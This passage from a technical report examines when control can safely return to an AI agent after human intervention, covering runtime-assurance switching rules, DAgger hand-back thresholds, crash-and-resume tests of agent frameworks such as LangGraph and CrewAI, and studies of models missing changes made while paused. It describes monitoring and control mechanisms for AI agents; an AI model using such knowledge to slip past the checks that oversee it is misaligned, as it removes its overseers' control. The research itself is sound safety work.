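Wu and colleagues let agents spend at most 12 of every 100 steps on checks. ERRAND's agent succeeded in 71.9% of the relevant steps, compared with 61.9% for an agent that rechecked eagerly without weighing whether a check was worth making, and 51.1% for one that never rechecked. With no limit, the eager agent spent 70.7% of its steps on checks and still did worse than ERRAND's agent did under the limit. Rechecking on a fixed schedule worked about as well as ERRAND when the facts changed at the expected pace, but its success fell from 68.3% to 46.7% when the pace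 was different.

ERRAND also depends on good estimates, and success dropped by 13 percentage points when they were uncalibrated. The tests used simulated worlds where the experimenters set how often facts changed, whereas a company may have little idea how often its suppliers change banks.

### When a trusted controller gives control back

Engineers who build drones and aircraft address the hand-back question formally with runtime assurance, in which a simple controller, proven safe, takes over when a more capable but unproven one is about to do something unsafe. A decision module monitors the system and switches between the two. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that in the traditional version, called the Simplex architecture, the simple controller then kept control permanently, and that there was little research on switching back.

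Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, set out a condition for the return. The decision module checks the system at intervals of $\Delta$. It may return control only from a set of states $R$ for which

$$\text{Reach}(R, *, 2\Delta) \subseteq S$$

where $S$ is the set of safe states, and the left side contains every state that the system could reach from $R$ within two intervals under any controller (hence the star). So even if the capable controller does the worst thing it can right after the hand-back, the system stays safe for two intervals. One wouldn't be enough, because the module may not notice the trouble until its next check, and the simple controller then needs time to take over.

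The condition assumes nothing about the capable controller's behavior except the range of commands it can give. Control can therefore be returned safely even if the bug that caused the takeover remains, provided the module can catch the next failure too. A clerk clearing an exception, by contrast, first asks whether the cause is gone. An unrepaired controller is still likely to fail the same way again, so Phan and colleagues added a step that retrains it.

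Desai and colleagues apply the condition to a drone's battery. The drone is safe while it has any charge left. The module takes over when the drone might not have enough charge to land after two more intervals of flying at the highest possible power use. For example, if a landing needs up to 20% of the battery and two intervals of flying can use up to 5%, the module takes over when the charge drops below 25%. It returns control only when the charge is above 85%.

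In 104 hours of simulated flight, the simple controllers stepped in 109 times to prevent a possible failure, and the capable ones were in charge more than 96% of the time. There were also 34 crashes. In each, the decision module switched correctly, but the computer failed to run the simple controller in time. The safety proof assumes that the simple controller runs on schedule. A company that relies on a clerk to step in makes much the same assumption, but the clerk may be away when needed.

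A human backup also lacks the proof of safety that SOTER requires of its simple controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace such a proof. In simulations, these checks prevented collisions between aircraft whose controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be to check both the agent's payments and the clerk's corrections against the ledger.

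Designers of runtime assurance systems usually plan for the fastest possible change. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common way to set the stopping point is to take the region from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe and shrink it by a margin based on the maximum rate of change. In the message-loss example, the approval was valid for four steps, based on an average change of 0.01 a step. If loss could rise by as much as 0.05 in a step, the approval would not be valid for even one step under a worst-case rule.

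### A stricter threshold for returning

The gap between 25% and 85% keeps the drone from landing repeatedly. If it could resume at 26%, it would soon be back at 25% and have to land again. Engineers call this gap hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every minute. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also requires a minimum time under the safe controller, because rapid switching can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable by itself.

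Experiments with robots that learn from people have tested rules for handing back control. In an older method, SafeDAgger, software predicts how far the robot's next action would differ from the human supervisor's. It calls the supervisor when the predicted difference exceeds a threshold and returns control when it falls below the same threshold. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) keeps the rule for calling the supervisor but changes the rule for returning control. The robot keeps proposing actions while the supervisor works, and it regains control only when the difference between its proposal and the supervisor's actual action falls below a stricter threshold than the one for calling the supervisor.

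A robot had to smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth in ten trials of each method. It succeeded in eight trials under the new rule and two under the old one, which often returned control too early. The supervisor performed more actions under the new rule, 43 instead of 34, but control changed hands only 21 times instead of 53. If each change takes as much effort as $L$ actions, the supervisor's total burden is $21L + 43$ under the new rule and $53L + 34$ under the old. The new rule is therefore less burdensome whenever $L$ is above about 0.28, as it nearly always is when a person has to stop other work and find out what the robot is doing.

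Ten trials of one task is a small sample, and the new rule changed two things at once: it used a different threshold, and it relied on measured disagreement instead of predicted disagreement. In simulations, going back to the prediction made results worse on two of three tasks, so at least part of the benefit comes from observing what the supervisor does. The two trials that still failed had a different cause, because the robot didn't ask for help when it should have.

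A follow-up, *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), adds an estimate of the risk that the robot will fail if it continues alone. If the supervisor is willing to help in 5% of steps, the robot asks for help when the risk is among the highest 5% it has met so far, or when the situation is similarly unfamiliar. The robot gets control back only if the risk is below the median and the action it proposes is close to the supervisor's. Both conditions are necessary because the risk estimate is reliable only in familiar situations, and agreement with the supervisor is a sign that the situation is familiar.

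Later work has kept the separation. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) uses one function to decide when to call a person and another to decide whether the person should continue. *BlenDAgger* (2026) removes the hand-back by blending the person's corrections with the robot's own movements. That can work for a robot arm, but a clerk's and an agent's decisions about a payment can't be blended in this way.

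### Office work without a measurable safe region

A battery runs down gradually, so a reading of 60% helps predict its charge a minute later. But an invoice goes from unpaid to paid in one step. Nobody can measure on Friday how close it is to being paid, and a week without changes doesn't help predict whether a colleague will pay it on Saturday.

Shraga and colleagues list what their rule needs to work in other settings: a meaningful numerical margin, a usable estimate of volatility, a reliable age for the approval, and a justified fallback. An office can usually get the age from timestamps. It often has a fallback too, since holding a payment for another day is mostly harmless, although Shraga and colleagues warn that doing nothing is not inherently safe. The margin and the volatility are harder to obtain. The company's cash balance has both, but payroll can empty the account on a day when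 recent averages would not predict it.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching is limited by how well engineers can describe the region from which the backup can recover. This limit applies even in engineering, where the quantities are physical. For an agent with access to email, a browser and a bank account, describing that region would be very hard.

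For facts that change in one step, it makes more sense to tie the approval to the current state and check it again just before acting. The surrounding software has to do this check, since agents often fail to. A small gap remains between the check and the payment, as it does with an expired lease.

SOTER's condition does carry over to harm that a company can cap. Let $\Delta$ be the time between two looks at what the agent is doing, $r$ the most it can pay out per hour, and $L$ the loss the company can bear. The agent may then run unattended if

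$$2\Delta \cdot r \le L$$

If someone checks every hour and the largest bearable loss is 50,000 euros, the payment limit is 25,000 euros an hour. If nobody checks during the 64 hours of the weekend, the limit falls to about 390 euros an hour, which is too little for the invoice in the example. The bank or a separate payment service has to enforce the limit, because the condition allows for the agent doing as much harm as it can.

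The formula doesn't help when an action does all its harm immediately. If the agent emails one supplier's bank details to another, a person who checks an hour later can't undo the disclosure. By SOTER's standard, handing back control isn't safe while the agent can send such messages without approval, so a person would still have to approve each one.

The cloth-folding robot's return rule may be the easiest to copy, because it requires no map of safe states. While the clerk works through the queue by hand, the agent drafts its own decision on each invoice, and it gets the queue back after they agree on enough invoices in a row. The run has to be quite long, because an agent that gets a quarter of invoices wrong still has about a 6% chance of agreeing with a perfect clerk ten times in a row. If forged invoices are rare, the run may not include one, or the clerk and the agent may both accept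 it as genuine.

Claude Code switches to manual approvals after repeated blocks. A rule with hysteresis would also set a separate threshold for switching back, and one harmless action would not be enough to meet it.

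## Tests of agent software that saves and restores its state

Even if the clerk's approval is current and the moment for handing back control is right, the invoice agent can still pay twice when its framework resumes it badly. Two preprints from August 2026 tested how well agent frameworks do this. Khan compared five frameworks with a formal definition of a correct resume. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, took agents that had finished ordinary computer tasks, restored them to an earlier checkpoint, and looked for pieces that no longer fitted together. (Theirs is not the group that built ERRAND.)

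### When frameworks save

In LangGraph, a developer writes the agent as a set of steps, called nodes, and sets the order in which they run. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, LangGraph saves a full checkpoint after every round of nodes and also stores each node's result as soon as that node finishes. If three nodes run in parallel and one fails, only the failed node should have to run again.

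Developers can choose how promptly LangGraph saves. In the safest mode, each checkpoint is on disk before the next step begins. In the fastest, LangGraph saves only when the run ends, fails or pauses for a person. The invoice agent could still resume after the weekend in that mode, but a crash halfway through Monday's work would lose everything since the pause. LangChain tells developers to wrap calls to outside services in "tasks". LangGraph stores the results of these tasks and reuses them on resuming instead of repeating the calls.

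By default, CrewAI saves a checkpoint after each finished task. CrewAI's *Checkpointing* says that a failed run can "resume without re-running completed work", but warns that the feature is an early release. CrewAI describes the automatic saves as best-effort. If one fails, the software logs the failure and continues the run, so the newest checkpoint can be older than the operator thinks.

In LlamaIndex's *Durable workflows*, the developer decides when to take a snapshot, or installs an optional runtime that records every step in a database. Microsoft's *Checkpointing and Resuming Workflows* describes saving a workflow's state at specific points so that it can resume even after its process has restarted. Inspect, the software for testing AI models from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has the same kind of feature. It saves only between an agent's turns and never pauses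 a tool call to do so.

All of these software systems save their state between steps. If a process crashes during a step, it returns to a point before that step, even if the step had already changed something in the outside world.

### Six properties of a correct resume

Khan defines a correct resume by six properties. The examples in the last column are invoice versions of what each property rules out.

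| Property | What it requires | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from the last recorded point, in the state recorded there | The agent continues after a crash with the invoice data it had at the very start |
| Effect exactly-once | No step's external effect happens twice in one run, however often the run stops or crashes | The agent pays, crashes and pays again |
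| Fork determinism | If a person deliberately answers the same question again, the new branch follows the new answer | The clerk changes "approve" to "reject", and a payment goes out |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save state that breaks the declared format | The checkpoint has a blank where the amount should be |
| Consume-once | One answer settles a question, and further copies of that answer do nothing | One approval reaches the agent twice and releases two payments |
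| Recovery determinism | The same saved record always leads to the same choice of what to skip and what to repeat | Two restarts from identical records differ, and only one of them pays |

The first property allows a program to run again from the start, as the replay systems do, as long as it takes every earlier effect from the record instead of carrying it out again. A framework that refused every resume would satisfy all six properties, so Khan also requires that the run eventually finish.

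To check that the properties can all hold at once, Khan wrote a small formal model of a run with three tasks, one of which required approval. A program checked all 59 reachable states and found no violation. A larger version with ten tasks and 7.4 million states gave the same result, and a formal proof extends the result to runs of any size. These findings apply to Khan's own reference design and don't establish that any real framework behaves that way.

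Khan does not claim that the list is complete, and leaves out the problem of loading an old checkpoint into a new version of the software. More importantly for anyone deciding whether a process can restart, the six properties cover only what the process itself did. The double payment in the weekend story violates none of them, because the agent paid only once and a colleague made the other payment on Saturday.

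### A repeated message or a second answer

Fork determinism and consume-once can require different responses to a repeated approval. Suppose the clerk has approved the invoice and the agent has paid it, and then a second "approve" arrives for the same query. If the network delivered the clerk's click twice, the agent should do nothing. If the bank returned the first transfer and the clerk has gone back to approve another, the agent should open a new branch and pay again.

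Khan proves that no system can get both cases right if the message doesn't indicate which it is. Let everything that the system can observe be identical in the two cases: the saved record, the text of the message, even the clock. The system then has no basis for responding differently, so a fixed rule is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help either. If the system opens a new branch with probability $p$, it handles a deliberate answer correctly with probability at most $p$, and an accidental copy with probability at most $1-p$. Since

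$$\min(p,\ 1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

it gets at least one of the two kinds wrong at least half the time. The argument resembles the one about the crashed payment, where a single record matched two different histories.

The remedy is to put the sender's intention into the message. It would be enough to include a flag meaning "new branch", a serial number for each deliberate answer, or an address that the framework reserves for branching. A company can also rule out one of the cases, for instance by forbidding anyone to answer a query twice.

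### How Khan tested the frameworks

Khan's main tests use short scripts instead of an agent with a language model. The scripts carry out an action that is unsafe to repeat, wait for a human decision, and crash at a chosen point. If an action happens twice, the framework must be responsible, because there is no model whose output could vary. Most of the crashes don't depend on timing, because the test kills the process only after a particular event has been written to disk.

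Khan also counted the actions independently of the framework. Each action increased a counter, and in the tests with a saved database it also added an entry to a separate ledger that the framework couldn't restore or overwrite. This mattered because a framework's own records can look right even after it has repeated an action.

The 47 numbered tests used framework versions current in mid-July 2026. Khan calls a result a violation only if it contradicts the framework's documentation or leaves saved state corrupt without warning. If the documentation describes a weaker guarantee, Khan records a difference instead.

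| Framework | Finished work after a crash or restore | A changed answer | Invalid state |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Runs again after a crash | Ignored | Saved |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Depends on how the developer writes the pause | Followed | Refused |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Runs again | Not tested | Not tested |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Doesn't repeat, but may be unable to resume | Not tested | Refused |
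| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Doesn't repeat | Not tested | Refused on loading |

### Finished work that runs again

The simplest crash test has two steps. The first finishes and the framework saves it, then the second fails and someone restarts the run. The first step shouldn't run again.

CrewAI repeated a step under both of its methods for saving this kind of workflow. The test workflow keeps a counter that should end at 11. With the older method it ended at 12, so a developer might notice the error. With the newer checkpoints it ended at the correct 11, but Khan's external count showed that the first step had run twice. CrewAI had rebuilt the counter from its starting value, which hid the repetition. If the step had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice and the workflow's own state would not have shown it.

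Of the two methods, only the newer one comes with CrewAI's promise not to rerun completed work. CrewAI makes the same promise for "crews", groups of agents that divide up tasks, but Khan hasn't tested those because they need live models.

When LangGraph resumed after pausing for a person, it didn't repeat finished work, but after a crash it reran a finished step even though the result was already on disk. Khan then killed the process after each of the five save operations in a two-step run. Finished work ran again after every save except the fifth, which comes at the end of the run, when nothing is left to repeat.

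Whether this breaks LangChain's promise depends a little on how one reads it. The promise covers a node that fails while others in the same round succeed, and a killed process is arguably a different kind of failure. In a further test with two parallel branches, the finished branch kept its result when the other raised an error and the same process tried again, but lost it when the process died. Khan counts the crash result as a violation and accepts that a clarification from the developers could change the label, though the customer's card is charged twice either way.

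With pydantic-graph, a crash mid-step left a file that the framework would not load, so the run could not resume and no action was repeated. That may be preferable to a second payment, but an agent spends most of its time inside steps, so most crashes would leave it unable to resume.

LlamaIndex lets developers write a pause in two ways. If they split the work into one step before the question and another after the answer, the first step doesn't run again. If they put the pause inside a single step, everything before it in that step runs again, and LlamaIndex's documentation warns developers to make that part safe to repeat.

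Khan killed processes while they were waiting for a person, in the three frameworks that can wait this way. In all three, the question was preserved, earlier actions stayed done, and the approved action happened once with the right answer. The invoice agent is at less risk while it waits over the weekend than during its few minutes of work on Monday morning.

### A changed answer that LangGraph ignored

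In another test, Khan paused a LangGraph run for a yes-or-no decision and answered yes. Khan then went back to the same checkpoint and answered no. LangGraph returned the result of the first answer without reporting that it had discarded the second. The same thing happened in all 80 runs of two further versions of the test, which used real models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In an earlier live run with an edited decision, the agent repeated the approved action with the old value.

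A clerk who approves the invoice, spots a mistake and returns to the checkpoint to reject it could therefore set off a second payment.

LangGraph saves the second answer, but when it prepares the step it uses the first answer it finds for that checkpoint. This rule also makes an accidental second copy of an answer harmless, so Khan regards the fault as a by-product of deliberate design. To test whether the rule explains the fault, Khan used it to write down predictions for four new sequences of questions and answers before running them. All four were correct. The most informative run had two separate questions, because the simpler explanation that LangGraph always uses the first answer it ever received would have led to the wrong prediction.

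LangChain says that developers can go back to an earlier checkpoint to replay a run or branch off a new one, and that questions to a person are always asked again during a replay. A developer who reads that would expect the new answer to count. The fault isn't new either, since Khan found it in all five LangGraph releases tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9. LlamaIndex passed the equivalent test, in which one copy of a snapshot was answered yes and another no, and each followed its own answer.

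LangGraph also failed to reject bad data. In Khan's test, a step put an empty value into a list that was supposed to hold only text, and LangGraph saved it. No error appeared when this happened in the last step. When it happened earlier, an error appeared one step later, but by then the corrupt checkpoint was on disk and LangGraph could no longer read the run's history.

### One approval and many actions

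When Khan sent LangGraph a second copy of an approval after the run had finished, LangGraph correctly did nothing. But when two processes used the same approval at the same time, the approved action happened twice in every one of ten attempts, on each of the two databases Khan tried.

Khan then varied the number of processes from 2 to 16 and spread their arrivals over up to 25 milliseconds. The 400 runs should have produced 400 actions, but they produced 2,628. When 16 processes started together, one approval set off 16 actions every time. In a separate experiment with two machines far apart, both carried out the action in all ten runs where the second machine arrived before the first had finished.

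The cause is an unprotected gap between reading and writing. Each process sees that the question is still open and starts the approved step. LangGraph doesn't reliably record the question as answered until the step is complete, so another process can start the same step while the first is still running it. The table gives the average number of actions from one approval when four processes resumed the same run, calculated from Khan's results on one of the databases.

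| Length of the approved step | All at once | Spread over 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 1 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 seconds | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 seconds | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

A step that calls a language model and then makes a payment can easily take ten seconds. If the clerk's browser gets no reply in that time and resends the approval, and a second server handles it, the supplier may well receive two payments. Khan doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice. A company that runs one process per job, without retries, would probably never see it.

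METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, runs those tests with its tool Hawk. Hawk will not resume a run while the old job is still going or while it can't confirm the job's state. The operator has to stop or clear the old job first.

### Where a repair has to go

Khan wrote a repair called REMIT, which sits between LangGraph and the database that holds its checkpoints. Khan first tried to stop multiple payments by adding a check when LangGraph saves the clerk's answer, so that a second process trying to save an answer got an error. But LangGraph saves the answer in the background while the approved step is already running, so the error arrived after the second payment. Khan also tried to fix the ignored answer by saving each answer under its own label. This failed too, because LangGraph selected the answer without using the labels.

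Both repairs worked once Khan moved them to the point where LangGraph reads its saved state. REMIT handles a changed answer by hiding the old one whenever someone explicitly returns to an earlier checkpoint. It handles simultaneous processes by using a row in the shared database that only one process can create. The first process to read the open question creates the row, and the others get an error before the step begins. The action happened exactly once in every run, with ten runs on each database and ten more with two machines.

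LangGraph reads the saved state the same way when someone only wants to inspect a waiting run, so with this protection on, inspecting the run could use up the approval. The protection is off by default because developers have to mark such reads as inspections.

REMIT also blocks saves of invalid state, and in single-process tests it added at most about 5% to the running time. Khan lists no fix for the finished steps that LangGraph reruns after a crash. With REMIT, the company would still need an idempotency key that the bank recognises, or some other way to find out whether a payment went through.

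Other software is designed around a complete log. Khan ran the same basic scenario on one such system, DBOS, which records each step's result in a database, and it passed every test. Its interface has the two features that Khan's proof requires: a separate command for branching and a key that identifies a repeated message. DBOS took 2.9 to 5.0 times as long to act on an answer as LangGraph did with its ordinary saving, but this delay matters little when a person has taken a weekend to answer. LlamaIndex offers DBOS as its optional runtime, but Khan did not test the two together.

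### Five mismatches after a restore

Khan asks whether the framework resumes correctly. Wu and colleagues observe that an agent can restore every saved item faithfully and still end up in a situation that never existed. They examined 12 systems and grouped them by what each one saves. LangGraph and CrewAI save the framework's own state, such as messages and task results. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, and Cline, a coding agent, save the project files. E2B, a service that gives agents an isolated computer in the cloud, saves that computer's whole disk and memory.

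They then describe five kinds of mismatch:

1. *Missing state.* The checkpoint leaves out something that the agent relies on. An agent might record that it has validated a configuration file, while the file itself sits in a temporary folder. After a crash, the folder comes back from an old template, and the agent deploys a file that nobody validated.
2. *Inconsistent state.* The checkpoint has all the parts, but they date from different moments. The agent's notes say that the tests passed, while the restored program is the version from before the fix. This is a failure of the consistency condition for snapshots.
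3. *A changed outside world.* The saved state no longer matches reality. A list of employees who may receive confidential documents, for example, still includes someone who has since left. Saturday's payment belongs here.
4. *A different second run.* The agent repeats a step and gets another result. Suppose a release agent runs a random selection of tests, finds a defect and crashes before saving that fact. On the second run it draws other tests, all of them pass, and the faulty program goes out.
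5. *A forgotten effect.* The action happened, but the checkpoint predates it. An agent that requests a new access key and crashes before noting it will request another, and the first key remains valid with nobody keeping track of it.

Wu and colleagues also demonstrate that attackers can exploit such mismatches, so they matter for security as well as reliability.

### How often the mismatches appeared

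To measure the five mismatches, Wu and colleagues used 347 tasks from two public benchmarks: 241 involved work at a computer's command line, and 106 involved operating systems, databases or a simulated household. They ran every task on five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. After each run, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own restore function and repeated the relevant later steps. The agents used the DeepSeek-V4 model. Other agents analysed the results by working out which steps depended on which pieces of state, then applying a fixed rule for each mismatch.

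The table gives the share of runs with at least one mismatch of each kind, calculated from their counts.

| System | Missing state | Inconsistent state | Changed world | Different second run | Forgotten effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
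| All runs | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

The first two columns suggest that saving more helps only if everything is saved at the same moment. Hermes and Cline include the project files and miss somewhat less state than LangGraph. But they save the files separately from the conversation, and about 70% of their runs ended with an inconsistent mix. Hermes restores the chosen version of the files but undoes only the latest turn of the conversation. Cline lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both, so the result depends partly on the user's choice. E2B's snapshot captures the disk and memory together, which eliminated both missing and inconsistent state in these tests but had no effect on anything outside the machine.

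The zero for CrewAI in the "changed world" column is hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues attribute it to CrewAI saving at the start of a task, before the agent has relied on anything outside, but when they describe the experiment, they write that it saves after each completed task.

They checked every case by hand and report that 98.7% of the mismatches they detected were real, and that they missed almost none, except for one in ten of the forgotten effects. The same team wrote the definitions and did the checking, so these figures mainly show that the automatic analysis applied the definitions as intended. The definitions are broad. A different second run counts if the changed output could alter the outcome of the task, and language models rarely do a long task the same way twice. In many of those runs, the second attempt may have been just as good as the first. (It can still matter for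 payments, as with the rewritten reference number in *ACRFence*.)

The percentages don't apply directly to an agent that has stopped for a clerk. The tested agents had finished their work and then went back to a random earlier point, with all the later changes to files and databases still there. A waiting agent normally continues from its latest checkpoint and has done nothing since, so the rates of inconsistent state and forgotten effects are probably too high for it. The rate for a changed world is probably too low, because nobody else was working in the test environment, while an accounts department keeps working when its agent stops. The benchmarks also contain few tasks with lasting effects on outside services, which Wu and colleagues give as the main reason for the 2.3% in the last column. That figure is therefore of little use for judging an agent that pays invoices all day.

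### Words that change their meaning over a weekend

Some of the dependence on the outside world comes from ordinary language. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions in the agents' saved state whose meaning depends on when or where someone reads them. "Now" appeared 222 times, "current state" 178 times and "previous run" 44 times. If the invoice agent's notes from Friday contain "pay everything due today" and it resumes on Monday, it will pay a different set of invoices. Wu and colleagues recommend saving the actual date, version or account instead. This takes little work and gives the clerk something definite to check.

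The researchers also noticed that second runs differed most where the saved state left the next step open. Sometimes it left out the order of the steps, what would count as success, or details about the installed software. A checkpoint with the note "look up the payment in the ledger, and pay only if it is absent" leaves less room for variation than one with the note "deal with the invoice". They didn't test how much such notes help.

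### Acting first or recording first

Because the benchmarks had so few external effects, Wu and colleagues built a separate test for such effects. It consists of 96 small workflows, of which 30 make a payment, 31 send a message, and 35 create or change a resource. Each workflow has two versions, one in which the agent acts and then records the action, and one in which it records the action first. The researchers forced a failure between the two operations and resumed from the latest checkpoint. They counted a run as failed if it repeated an action or skipped one that hadn't happened.

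Acting before recording failed in 90 of the 96 workflows, and recording before acting failed in 93. The kind of action made almost no difference. For example, 28 of the 30 payments failed in one order and 29 in the other.

Recovery theory already explains why neither order is safe, and the experiment confirms that current frameworks add nothing that would solve the problem for the developer. The researchers placed every failure at the worst possible moment, so the 94% and 97% are not the chances that a crash causes trouble. The small difference between the two figures is also not a reason to act first.

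Wu and colleagues recommend external safeguards, such as idempotency or a lasting record of effects. They didn't run the 96 workflows with these safeguards, so the test doesn't measure how many failures the safeguards would prevent.

### Saving the whole machine, or refusing to go back

Khan describes another recovery system, Crab, which saves an agent's isolated computer, including its files and running processes, from the software layer beneath it. When Crab restores the agent, it supplies the model's earlier replies from storage so that the agent doesn't repeat completed actions. If that works as described, it should help with missing state, inconsistent state and second runs that differ from the first. It couldn't detect a payment that someone had made by hand.

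DART, again in Khan's description, is meant to certify that a rollback is acceptable before it happens. A rollback can be technically possible but still wrong because other steps have already used the results. For example, if the invoice agent has paid a supplier and another agent has filed the month's tax return based on that payment, restoring the invoice agent to its Friday state removes the basis for the return.

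Khan criticizes both for assuming that the framework's own resume function works. Correctly deciding to let the invoice agent return to Friday's checkpoint is of limited use if LangGraph then ignores the clerk's new answer.

### Which versions the results cover

Khan's results apply to particular releases, and the software changes quickly. Two related faults appeared in LangGraph's 1.1 series, one of which made the step before a pause run again, and both were gone by version 1.2.9. The 2.x series of pydantic-graph no longer has the saving feature that Khan tested. Khan used version 4.1.1 of the library that handles LangGraph's checkpoints. LangChain's later *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2* repeats the claim that successful nodes don't run again, but this doesn't show whether the behavior has changed. Wu and colleagues cite CrewAI's documentation for version 1.15.16, while Khan tested 1.15.2.

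Outsiders can't yet rerun Khan's tests in full. REMIT is available as an installable package, but Khan is keeping the repository with the tests and models private until publication, though reviewers can get access on request. Khan, who works alone, repeated most of the tests on other machines, but that is not an independent check. Khan discloses in the preprint that one record of a repeated test was a copy of the original with the machine's name changed. Nobody noticed at first because everyone expected identical results. Khan has since added a check for copied timestamps.

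Other people had already reported the ignored answer, the invalid state and CrewAI's repeated steps as bugs, and Khan then reproduced them under controlled conditions. The repeated work after a crash in LangGraph and the unreadable file in pydantic-graph are Khan's own observations, so those two findings depend more on the private tests.

A company can check the crash behavior of its own version without waiting for the repository. The test needs a two-step workflow whose first step adds a line to a file that the framework doesn't manage. A developer kills the process during the second step, resumes the run and counts the lines. The count has to come from that file, because in CrewAI the workflow's own counter was correct even though the step had run twice.

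## Experiments on whether AI agents notice what changed while they were stopped

If the framework restores everything correctly, on Monday the invoice agent has its message history, its draft payment and the clerk's answer, and it can look up the ledger at any time. The language model then determines whether the agent checks the ledger and acts on what it finds.

Ordinary benchmarks rarely test whether agents notice what changed while they were stopped, because each step starts as soon as the last one ends. But *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 sessions of coding agents in production and found that the agents often pause for a person's approval or next instruction, sometimes overnight.

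### An appointment that had already passed

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, tested what models do when a user reopens an old conversation. In one case, a user books a health check for 6 May, and the notes include instructions to fast, bring her papers and rest early. She comes back on 5 June and asks how to plan her evening. The notes are still an accurate record of her booking, but the appointment was a month ago, and nobody has recorded whether she went.

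The researchers kept the notes and the question the same and varied only the date and how the model learned it. They collected 940 responses from five models, all of which could call a clock. Four of the five compared dates almost perfectly when asked to (69 or 70 correct out of 70). These four looked up the date in 105 of the 112 conversations that resumed after the appointment, but 42 of the 92 answers that the judge could score after a lookup still treated the appointment as upcoming.

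Su and colleagues pooled 346 responses in which the model had the current date and its reasoning was visible. In 342 of them, the reasoning mentioned that the appointment had passed, but in 116 of those the model still advised the user to prepare for it. In the health check case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash noted that 6 May was a month ago, then told the user to write down the appointment time, check the clinic's location and go to bed early.

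Nearly all of these cases came from two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (58 of 87 responses) and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (53 of 88). There were 5 in 87 responses from hy3 and none in 84 from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Because the behavior varies between models, a company would have to test its own model to know whether it behaves this way.

Su and colleagues then gave the models more help. The table compares matched cases, with the unaided result first.

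| What the model received | Answers that treated the event as upcoming |
|---|---|
| The current date in the user's message | 71, falling to 28 (of 118) |
| The result of a clock lookup | 73, falling to 32 (of 124) |
| Both dates and whether the event had passed | 73, falling to 0 (of 123) |

Some models needed only to be given the current date. The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, never looked up the date after the event, and supplying it with a clock result cut its errors from 25 to 0 in 26 cases. The same result cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's errors only from 21 to 19 in 25 cases. That model could already work out that the date had passed, so an inability to do the arithmetic can't explain its errors. It did much better when it was told that the date had passed than when it had worked this out itself.

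A longer gap did not help the models notice that the event had passed. When they received the clock result, they treated the event as upcoming in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and in 30 of 93 after 120 days. Su and colleagues suspect that the models took "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes to mean the new evening and the day after. They didn't test this, but agents' checkpoints do contain such words, whose meaning depends on when they are read.

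Stating that the date had passed had a side effect. Of 189 such responses, 102 suggested that the event had taken place, which nobody knew. That count includes hedged mentions, so fewer responses made an unfounded assumption. An invoice agent that learns only that the due date has passed might also assume that someone has paid. The message should therefore also state what is unknown, such as "due on Saturday, payment status not checked".

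The conversations were all synthetic and in Chinese, and they all ended with the same question about the evening. Another language model did most of the scoring, and when the researchers repeated 48 of the cases, the verdict stayed the same in only 35. The models being tested also gave advice instead of taking actions. An agent about to move money might be more careful, but the study gives no evidence either way.

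### Finding a change when asked and looking without being asked

The health check notes at least contain a date that could prompt a comparison. Nothing in the invoice agent's notes hints at Saturday's payment, so the agent would have to look for it without a particular reason to do so.

In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) measured how often models account for events that happened after their training data ended. They used real events from February to June 2026 and asked a direct and an indirect question about each. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March. The direct question was whether he was alive, and the indirect one was which veteran British computer scientists could write a new foreword for a book on language design. An answer that recommended Hoare counted as wrong. All the models could search the web.

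The table shows the share of questions about people who had died that models answered correctly, using their provider's own search tool and high reasoning effort.

| Model | Asked directly | Asked indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 64.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86% | 34.5% |

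The median gap was 27.5 percentage points, and 40.5 at low effort. The gap was smaller for people who had left an official post (15 points at high effort), perhaps because models predict that officeholders will change.

Phukan and colleagues also gave the models a common search tool that let the researchers see every query. The instructions gave the current date and the end date of the model's training data, and told the model to search before answering anything that might depend on recent events. Even then, most failures on questions about deaths happened because the model never ran a search that could have revealed the death. This accounted for at least 75% of failures in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort setting. At low effort, Claude Opus 4.7 did not search for 68% of these questions. When it searched at least twice, it was right 79% of the time, close to the other models.

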